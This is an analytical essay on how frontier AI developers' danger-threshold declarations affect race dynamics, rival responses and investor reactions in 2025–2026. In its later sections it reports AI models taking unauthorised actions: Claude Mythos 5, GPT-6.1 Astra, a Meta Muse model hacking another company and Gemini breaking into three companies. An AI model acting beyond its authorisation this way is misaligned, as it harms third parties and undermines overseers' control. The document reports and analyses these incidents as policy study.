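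The main disagreement with Shevlane and colleagues is therefore about whether a developer that is behind can catch up by cutting corners. News of a lead is dangerous if skipping a month of safety testing would put the follower back in front, but a follower that is a year behind gains very little by skipping the tests. In these models, a declaration that exaggerates the lead can make a follower hold back, because it believes it is hopelessly behind even if the true gap is small. Accurate news that the race is nearly tied is more dangerous, and most of the developers that made declarations were nearly tied with their rivals in general ability.

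### When companies can see each other slow down

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down and wait to see whether its rival does the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than racing. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

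Fudenberg and Koh asked when the companies would choose to "pace" (both advance only as fast as safety research) without a government requiring it. When the risk of disaster is low, the profits from racing outweigh it and the companies can't sustain pacing. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium (neither company can gain by departing from it on its own) and constant racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each company will do whichever it expects the other to do.

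Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a delay of L. A company could race secretly during the delay and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival noticed. If safety research moves at half of racing speed and the delay is six months, that lead would equal three months of full-speed progress. The rival would then start racing too, but the first company would keep its lead. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is below some limit.

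That limit depends on how dangerous it is to race. We can solve their equation for the simple case in which the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. In one of their examples, profits rise at a rate of 2 with a company's own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and g is 0.5. With these values, both equilibria exist when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1. Pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but companies can tolerate about seven times as much secrecy in the most dangerous of these cases as in the least dangerous.

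So visibility helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it often hurts. Armstrong's teams use information about their rivals only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to check that a rival is holding back, and respond if it isn't. The newer model is closer to the AI industry in this respect, because developers release models every few months and watch each other closely. It is less realistic in assuming that there are only two companies and that a disaster would end profits for both. A real accident might ruin one developer and leave its rival with more customers.

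A declaration made before release shortens the delay before rivals learn of a company's progress. Twenty-seven days before it released Astra, OpenAI told its rivals that the model might have reached the Critical level. But a company that was secretly racing would have no reason to declare its progress voluntarily, and pacing works only if its rival finds out anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company and report on internal progress. A declaration could also end an existing truce, because in the equilibrium they describe, each company starts racing as soon as it sees that the other has exceeded the agreed pace.

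### How far a declaration should change a rival's mind

In most of these models, competitors learn each other's capabilities directly. A declaration is much weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule can show how much weaker. Suppose a rival starts with even odds that the declaring developer is ahead. It updates those odds by multiplying them by the probability that a developer who was ahead would make the declaration, divided by the probability that one who was behind would make it.

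The percentages in the next table are made up to illustrate the calculation. A developer can make a precautionary declaration whenever it can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, so leaders and followers both make them often, but followers rarely make confirmed declarations.

| Kind of declaration | Leaders who make it | Followers who make it | Belief in a lead after the declaration | Belief in a lead if there is none |
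|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Confirmed | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

For the precautionary declaration, the odds become 80 to 60, or 80 / (80 + 60) = 57%, so the rival should hardly change its mind. For the confirmed declaration, the odds are 50 to 10, or 83%.

The two rows differ because followers make the two kinds of declaration at different rates. A company that declares whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold will also make declarations about ordinary models, so its rivals should treat its declarations as weaker evidence that it leads.

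When a developer makes a precautionary declaration and later a confirmed one, as OpenAI did with Astra, a rival can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose that every confirmed declaration follows a precautionary one. The first statement should then add nothing once the rival has seen the second. The rival moves to 57% after the first statement and to 83% after the second. If it treated the two as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios, it would reach 87%.

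A company's silence can also be evidence, but only if the company has a threshold that it could have declared crossed. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the lack of a cyber declaration gave rivals no reason to lower their estimates of Claude's hacking ability.

The race models also depend on the size of the lead, and a declaration reveals little about its size. Suppose again that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a developer truthfully declares that its model has passed a threshold of 0.5. A rival at 0.4 now knows that it is behind, but the gap could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. With e = 1 and full public knowledge, gaps of those sizes would lead to safety levels from 0.1 to 0.6. A rival at 0.7 learns even less. Its estimate of the chance that the other developer is ahead rises from 30% to 60%.

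This example also raises a problem for the suggestion that developers set their reporting thresholds high, because a higher threshold makes each report more revealing. If the threshold is 0.9, fewer developers cross it, so rivals see fewer reports. But when a developer does cross it, a rival at 0.4 learns that it is between 0.5 and 0.6 behind, a much more precise estimate than a lower threshold would give.

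### Which parts of a declaration are costly

A rival should trust a declaration more if a developer without the lead would lose more than it gained by copying it. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of costly signals and AI, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner distinguish four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, pay a sunk cost that it will never recover, accept instalment costs that it keeps paying over time, or pay a reducible cost that is high at first but that it can later offset.

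The table applies these categories to the declarations of 2025 and 2026.

| Part of the declaration | Kind of cost | Would it cost a developer without the lead more? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rating | Almost none | No |
| Promising to publish evidence by a deadline | Tied hands | Yes, if it has no such evidence |
| Letting outsiders test the model and publish the results | Tied hands | Yes, if the tests would contradict it |
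| Pausing training | Sunk | Perhaps, if a rival is close behind |
| Restricting access | Instalment, partly reducible | Usually less, because its model would sell less |
| Monitoring the model's use | Instalment | About the same |
| Building stronger security | Reducible | About the same |

The most convincing item is a promise of evidence, such as Anthropic's promise to release its reports of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic could make this promise easily because it had the evidence, so the promise was a better signal of capability than many things that were harder for the company to do. However, it could not show that the model was better than a rival's.

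Pausing is harder to interpret, since a developer that is comfortably ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken. Suppose a pause costs any developer $100 million in delay, a developer with a close rival also expects to lose $300 million in sales to it, and looking like the leader is worth $250 million. A developer with a comfortable lead gains $150 million by pausing, while one with a close rival loses $150 million. In this invented case, only a developer with a comfortable lead pauses, so observers can infer from a pause that the developer is ahead.

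But a better model also earns more, so each week of delay costs its developer more. If the delay cost the leader $300 million, it wouldn't pause either. A pause can also have an unrelated cause, as OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in did.

Restricted access is weak evidence of capability, because a developer loses little by withholding a mediocre model. It loses a lot by withholding an excellent one, which is good evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but outsiders can estimate the loss only if they already know how good the model is. The developer can also recover part of the loss by charging selected customers high prices.

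Security measures cost a developer less with each declaration. Anthropic had to build its ASL-3 protections before it could apply them to Claude Opus 4, but it could reuse much of that work for later models.

Public commitments constrain a developer only if it can't easily change them. OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model should make the company reluctant to use that rating for publicity. But OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue, and it can rewrite the framework. A rival could reasonably conclude that giving a model this rating would constrain OpenAI somewhat, but less than the text of the rule suggests.

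*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI developers. The players running companies tended to stress safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. This evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players may behave more recklessly than executives with real companies to lose. Still, it is a reason to give more weight to what a developer gives up than to what it says about safety.

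### The laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see who is ahead. They recruited participants online and paired them, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

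A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk in the 60% group. Losers faced no setback, and one player's setback did not hurt the other.

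The researchers predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that people in the 90% group would play more safely than those in the 60% group, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and those who picked riskier gambles did not play more recklessly. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing some of these results, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

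The rules may partly explain why the 60% and 90% groups behaved so similarly. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race and earns 110.4 points, but carries a setback risk of one ninth of the group's maximum, so the expected payoff is about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. A few unsafe moves could be well worth the risk in either group, and the higher maximum made little difference to someone who used them sparingly.

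After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just played Safe and were in about an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.7; coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.192). Such a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

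The estimate was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. The coefficient in that analysis was 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have contained two reckless players, whose choices would resemble each other's even if neither was reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

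The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead went with less unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result was not statistically significant when the researchers did not adjust for each player's first choice. It also reversed direction when the player had just played Unsafe (the combined coefficient is about +0.17 if the opponent had just played Safe). In simpler analyses that estimated a single effect of position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. One likely reason is that unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to be in front.

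The experiment therefore offers some support for the idea that people match a competitor's risk-taking, but only limited support for the idea that being behind makes them reckless. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment had no such shared danger, so players had no reason to hold back for fear that a race would end badly for both of them. An AI company might have that reason, and it might also have regulators, customers and employees who would object if it cut corners.

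The players made no announcements. After each round, both saw exactly how far each had advanced, what the other had chosen and how much risk each had accumulated, so they could not exaggerate or hide their progress and never had to judge whether a claim was true. The experiment tests how people respond to known positions in a race, whereas a developer reading a rival's declaration has to infer the rival's position from a rating and perhaps a few scores. To study declarations directly, researchers would have to hide the players' positions and let them choose whether to announce that they had passed a threshold.

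## How rival developers responded

After a developer declares that its model has crossed a danger threshold, rivals' executives comment on it, and the rivals continue to release, restrict or postpone their own models. Both the comments and the decisions are easy to overinterpret, because executives have a reason to belittle a competitor's model, and a product released a week after the declaration may have taken a year to prepare.

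A rival's next move has at least three possible explanations. The rival may be responding to the declaration, it may be launching something it had already planned, or both firms may have made the same technical progress at about the same time and would each have had something to announce anyway. Internal accounts would be the best evidence, because they could show whether a company changed a product or a date after the declaration. Earlier public notices also help, because a company that promised a product in December did not get the idea from a competitor's announcement the following April.

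OpenAI releases models so often that one is likely to follow an Anthropic announcement within four weeks by coincidence. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, then GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 on 23 April, an average of one every 38 or 39 days. If those releases were evenly spaced, an Anthropic announcement on a random day would have about a 73% chance of coming less than four weeks before an OpenAI release, and about an 18% chance of coming less than one week before. So even if a company that was responding always released something within four weeks, seeing such a release should multiply the odds of a response by only 1.4 (1 / 0.73). If it always released something within one week, a release in that time should multiply the odds by 5.5.

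| Declaration or announcement | Rival's next moves | Days later | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | OpenAI forecasts High in biology, 18 June, and rates ChatGPT agent High, 17 July | 27 and 56 | Already planned |
| OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 0 | Parallel progress |
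| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | 7 | Already planned, with timing and wording perhaps a response |
| The same | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | Parallel progress |
| The same | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | 30 | Next step in an existing programme |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra, 7 August 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 25 | Unclear |
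| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, 1 September | 0 | Already under way |

### The biology notices and the February releases

Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement came four weeks before OpenAI's biology notice of June 2025 and could have prompted it, but most of the work the notice describes takes longer than that. Trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create OpenAI's test data, and the company had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how AI might be used in a physical laboratory. A board committee had reviewed the plan. Early versions of the safeguards were already running on o3, which was released before the ASL-3 announcement. OpenAI did not date these steps, so some may have followed Anthropic's announcement, but it is very unlikely that all of them did.

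A company can write a notice in a few days, so Anthropic may still have influenced when OpenAI published. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic, but it warned that "not all organizations will take the same precautions," although Anthropic had just taken similar ones. For example, both companies had limited the flow of data out of their systems. This is a standard defence against theft, so the similarity does not show that one company copied the other.

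Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day, so neither company could have built its model in response to the other's release, though either could have moved its launch by a few days to compete for attention. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, called them "dueling releases" and described a wider fight between the companies that week. Anthropic had bought television commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest."

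OpenAI had also prepared the public for its High rating. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) noted that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biology.

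OpenAI did the same with Astra the following summer. The first High rating in biology came 29 days after OpenAI's warning, the High rating in cybersecurity 57 days after, and the Critical rating 25 days after. Given these intervals, a rival's launch in the same week is unlikely to have caused any of the ratings. A competitor that waits for the formal rating before reacting also loses several weeks.

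### OpenAI's cyber models after Mythos Preview

There is stronger evidence of a rival responding in April 2026. One week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that had extra training in security work and refused fewer requests. It could, for example, look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

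Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's apparent "answer to Claude Mythos." Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) said the launch could be attributed to "Anthropic envy," but described it as the beginnings of a safer way to release models that could do damage in the wrong hands.

However, OpenAI had promised a programme of this kind in its December notice, four months before Mythos. It opened the programme on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invited security teams to express interest in models more capable or more permissive than the public ones. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another cybersecurity product. OpenAI had probably begun work on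 that product before the announcement, since two days is very little time to conceive a product and for a reporter to hear of it.

OpenAI could still have hurried the last steps, because fine-tuning (giving an existing model some additional training) is much quicker than building a new model. Parts of OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also read like an argument against Project Glasswing, though OpenAI did not name it. The company rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and said it would extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic had just chosen about fifty organisations.

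OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. No developer can train a leading model from scratch that quickly, so the two companies had independently developed models with similar hacking abilities, though OpenAI may have adjusted its launch date in response.

OpenAI then announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which reporters called its Mythos rival. A source told Axios that the new model was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, already had this ability. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had mainly trained the new version to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

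OpenAI showed how the levels of access differ using a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a working attack on it. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack and took over a test machine. A competitor would have been wrong to infer a leap in ability from the launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber, two weeks after GPT-5.5, because the change was in the model's permissions.

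### Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

OpenAI's executives harshly criticized how Anthropic presented Mythos. The week after the announcement, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

Altman said something similar in public later that month, on the *Core Memory* podcast. He argued that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify it. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on people, and then offers them a shelter for $100 million, but only if they are chosen as customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports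 that he also accepted that part of the case for control was real, because there would be "legitimate safety concerns."

Anthropic offered its Project Glasswing partners $100 million in credit rather than charging them that amount, so Altman's bomb shelter comparison describes the project poorly. But he was right that Anthropic chose its customers, and that a frightening announcement helped sell the product.

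Neowin described Altman as unconvinced by Anthropic's claims, but the remarks it quotes are about motives, and he did not say that Mythos Preview was weak. In the passages that Platformer published, Dresser attacked Anthropic's accounting and said it had failed to buy enough computing power, but she did not call the model weak either. A competitor who thought the model was ordinary would have had every reason to say so. This is only slight evidence that OpenAI's leaders took it seriously, because Altman may have preferred to use GPT-5.5 to show that Mythos Preview was ordinary.

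Both executives also had commercial reasons to attack. Anthropic's latest reported annualised revenue was $30 billion, against $25 billion for OpenAI, and both companies were considering a stock market listing. Dresser told staff that Anthropic had inflated its figure by $8 billion. Platformer found that the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently and that accounting rules allow both methods.

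A few days after the Mythos announcement, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house, and Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found the request unconvincing. Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

In October 2025, six months before Mythos appeared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in the company's favour. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it." Because the accusation predates Mythos, Altman's version of it is weak evidence of what he inferred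 from the model's results.

Neither Neowin nor Platformer quotes a reply from Anthropic, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to Dresser's memo, calling it a caricature that "encourages tribalism at a time when safety cooperation is urgently needed." In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to a wise but very slow creature that has to be roused before it will defend its forest. That comparison gives a reason to warn early, but it does not answer the complaint that Anthropic makes money from the warning.

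### How the two companies' access rules converged

On 30 April, Altman announced that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5-Cyber first "to critical cyber defenders," who had to apply with their credentials and say how they planned to use it. The headline of one news report was *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*.

The suggestion of hypocrisy was only partly fair. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5 to the public and restricting a version that refused fewer requests, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview itself. Anyone could apply to OpenAI for the restricted version, although OpenAI decided who received it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was checking customers' identities and purposes, and that Anthropic was picking favourites.

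In June OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model. Altman told staff that this approach was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had asked for the limit. Rivals should therefore not have treated the limited rollout as a sign that OpenAI was ahead, or as an imitation of Anthropic.

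In September OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group. It admitted that this would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI had objected to much the same problem in April, when it argued against deciding centrally who could defend themselves. Anthropic moved the other way in October and let security professionals apply for access, so each company had adopted part of the other's original approach.

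Imitation is one explanation. Another is that both companies faced the same problem, since a security engineer and a criminal may ask a model for exactly the same thing. They could also share ideas through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support. OpenAI said in its December notice that it was working through the forum to agree on how attackers might misuse the developers' models. A developer can adopt a competitor's safeguard after hearing about it there, without drawing any conclusion from a declaration that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

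### The pauses of August 2026

Anthropic used OpenAI's August pauses to present itself as the safer company. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

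Anthropic disclosed its pause after OpenAI did, but this doesn't mean that it copied OpenAI. It paused after two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. If the pause lasted several weeks, it had probably begun before Axios published. OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a pause, but that would be a smaller effect than persuading it to stop training.

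In August OpenAI gave three reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's possible Critical rating and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not mention competitors, but that alone is weak evidence that they played no part, because companies rarely name a rival as a reason even when it has influenced them. However, the break-in is such an obvious cause that there is little reason to credit a rival's announcement.

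Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the same day Astra received its Critical rating. OpenAI had been publicly investigating the rating since 7 August, so Anthropic's release cannot have prompted that investigation. It is less clear whether Astra led Anthropic to release its model sooner. The 25 days between OpenAI's first statement and Anthropic's launch were enough to bring a release date forward, but far too few to train a new leading model. To find out, anyone outside Anthropic would need an internal account or an earlier release plan to compare with the actual date.

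### Did caution spread?

If a declaration makes rivals more cautious, some of them should slow down without having had an accident of their own. Most of the slowdowns in 2026 came after the developer had an accident of its own. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its Critical model, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

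Giving up a launch is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It is weak evidence that a rival's caution had influenced the company, because the model's behaviour was reason enough. Amodei had called for slower development in an essay earlier that September, which may have made the decision easier to defend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the wait for a new flagship was fairly short.

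Other developers had accidents too. Meta disclosed in August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a misconfigured test. In September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Every leading developer therefore had reasons to tighten its controls in the same few months, whether or not a competitor had announced that a model had crossed a threshold. Google's late disclosure also suggests that its rivals' openness had not made it eager to disclose its own incidents.

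Anthropic's decision of 30 November is the best candidate for an example of a developer acting cautiously without an accident prompting it. Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous amount of data. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

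Amodei pointed out that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. OpenAI had released a new flagship the same month, so Anthropic was slowing down when a simple race model might have predicted that it would hurry. The delay risked Anthropic's position, but it is ambiguous as a signal of who leads, because Anthropic might have been comfortable enough to wait or might have been willing to fall behind. Amodei justified the delay by the need for a higher standard of safety and did not claim a lead.

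Anthropic had also completed a record stock market listing eleven days earlier, so it was in a better financial position to delay than it had been in the spring. Outsiders still have to take its word that no large run began before January. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, which would give rivals evidence beyond a company's own blog post.

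Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days, which gives some idea of how far it will go alone. A company that expected others to follow its example might be willing to wait longer. Amodei said that voluntary commitments were not sufficient, because a single developer that ignored them could put the public at risk.

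### Did haste spread?

OpenAI moved quickly in April, but showing that it was hasty would require evidence that it skipped tests, weakened safeguards or brought a launch forward because of Mythos Preview. Its published plans make the quick succession of products look less suspicious. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber through a vetting programme, which suggests that it cared about more than catching up.

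There is better evidence that Anthropic's alarm failed to slow OpenAI down. One week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, OpenAI wrote that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models. By the end of the month, it was selling the public a model with nearly the same hacking ability. OpenAI may have been right about its safeguards. But if one company withholds a model and a rival sells a similar one within weeks, the first company loses revenue and its decision does less to hinder attackers than it intended.

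Axios observed in August that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, and that "neither is stopping." The leading developers had begun to speak of "pacing" and had signed a joint letter about it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a game between two companies suggests that an understanding about pacing depends on each company seeing what the other does. But in 2026 each still learned of the other's pauses mostly afterward.

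American executives mention Chinese developers mainly as a reason not to stop entirely. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He estimated that the gap between American and Chinese models was generally six to twelve months, so Anthropic's six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. That estimate explains why Anthropic thought the delay was acceptable, but it doesn't show how Chinese developers interpreted the declarations. They could not check Anthropic's claims by buying access to its models, because Anthropic bars Chinese firms from using them.

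## How investors responded

Share prices are worth checking for what people really made of a declaration, because investors lose money if they misjudge a model, while executives risk little by belittling a rival's. But Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so almost all the price evidence concerns other companies, mainly sellers of security software.

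### Abnormal returns and the Mythos leak

Financial economists use an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. They fit a line to the share's daily returns over an earlier period to see how it normally moves with the market, then subtract the movement that the line predicts for the day of the news. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRm)

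R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. β is the number of points the share usually moves when the market moves by one point, and α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move.

In March 2026, draft blog posts about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, became public because Anthropic had mistakenly left them in an open data store. The drafts called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed." On 27 March, shares in Palo Alto Networks fell 6.43%, CrowdStrike 5.85%, Zscaler 5.89% and Tenable 9.70%, according to Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* reports similar falls for the same companies partway through the day, of between 5.4% and 8.3%. The S&P 500 fell by about 1%, though this figure comes from ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks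 Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports.

If α is 0 and β is 1, the market's movement predicts a 1% fall for Palo Alto Networks. Its abnormal return was then −6.43 − (−1), or about −5.4 points, which accounts for about $6.3 billion of the company's $7.5 billion loss in market value. The result doesn't depend much on these assumptions. The abnormal return would be −4.9 points with a β of 1.5, or −4.4 points if β were 1 but the index had fallen by 2%.

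The formula can't show that the leak caused the fall, because its result also includes the effect of any other news about security software that day. Palo Alto Networks also fell 7% on 16 October, with no comparable announcement. *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* (Moadel, 2026) attributed that drop to worries about how AI companies were financing their spending. The falls in the four shares also aren't independent pieces of evidence, since investors often sell a whole sector at once.

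### Fear for the security business

Security shares fell again after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the closing prices for that Thursday, when the broad market indexes rose. Shares that normally move with the market should have risen too, so their abnormal returns were more negative than the falls in price.

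| News in 2026 | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude Code Security, 20–24 February | nearly −17% | −8.6% | −11% |
| Mythos drafts leak, 27 March | −5.85% | −6.43% | −5.89% |
| Two days after the Mythos announcement, 9 April | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% |

The February row is the most useful for interpreting the other two. Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans programs for flaws, as an ordinary product, without declaring any model dangerous. Security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026), and CrowdStrike then had its worst four days since 2022. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* pointed out that Palo Alto Networks had also published weak results that week. Investors evidently sold these shares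 without any warning about danger, once they had reason to think that an AI company might take the vendors' customers.

Reporters gave much the same reason in March. Digital Today described a concern that tools from AI companies "such as Anthropic and OpenAI" would put pressure on security vendors' growth and prices. If investors feared this, the vendors' shares would fall whether Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI or was only catching up, because the vendors could lose customers to either company.

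Some analysts doubted that the fear was justified. The bank Berenberg argued that the leaked functions were not new in principle, because Claude already had Claude Code Security. Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reported that analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, thought a model like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. More attacks could mean more business for the companies whose shares were falling. dpa-AFX's *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) reported that investors were worried about both stronger attacks and weaker demand for conventional tools, which should push vendors' sales in opposite directions.

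Stephens' view looked better by June. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported that Mythos had increased demand for security software. CrowdStrike still fell 7% that day because its forecasts disappointed investors who had expected more. In September, security shares rose sharply after a weekend in which OpenAI and Anthropic expressed concerns about safety, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Cybersecurity Stocks Soared, AI Soured*. These shares had fallen in spring on news that AI was becoming more dangerous, but similar news accompanied a rally in autumn. It would be hard to use them to measure who leads, since investors kept changing their minds about whether dangerous AI was good or bad for security vendors.

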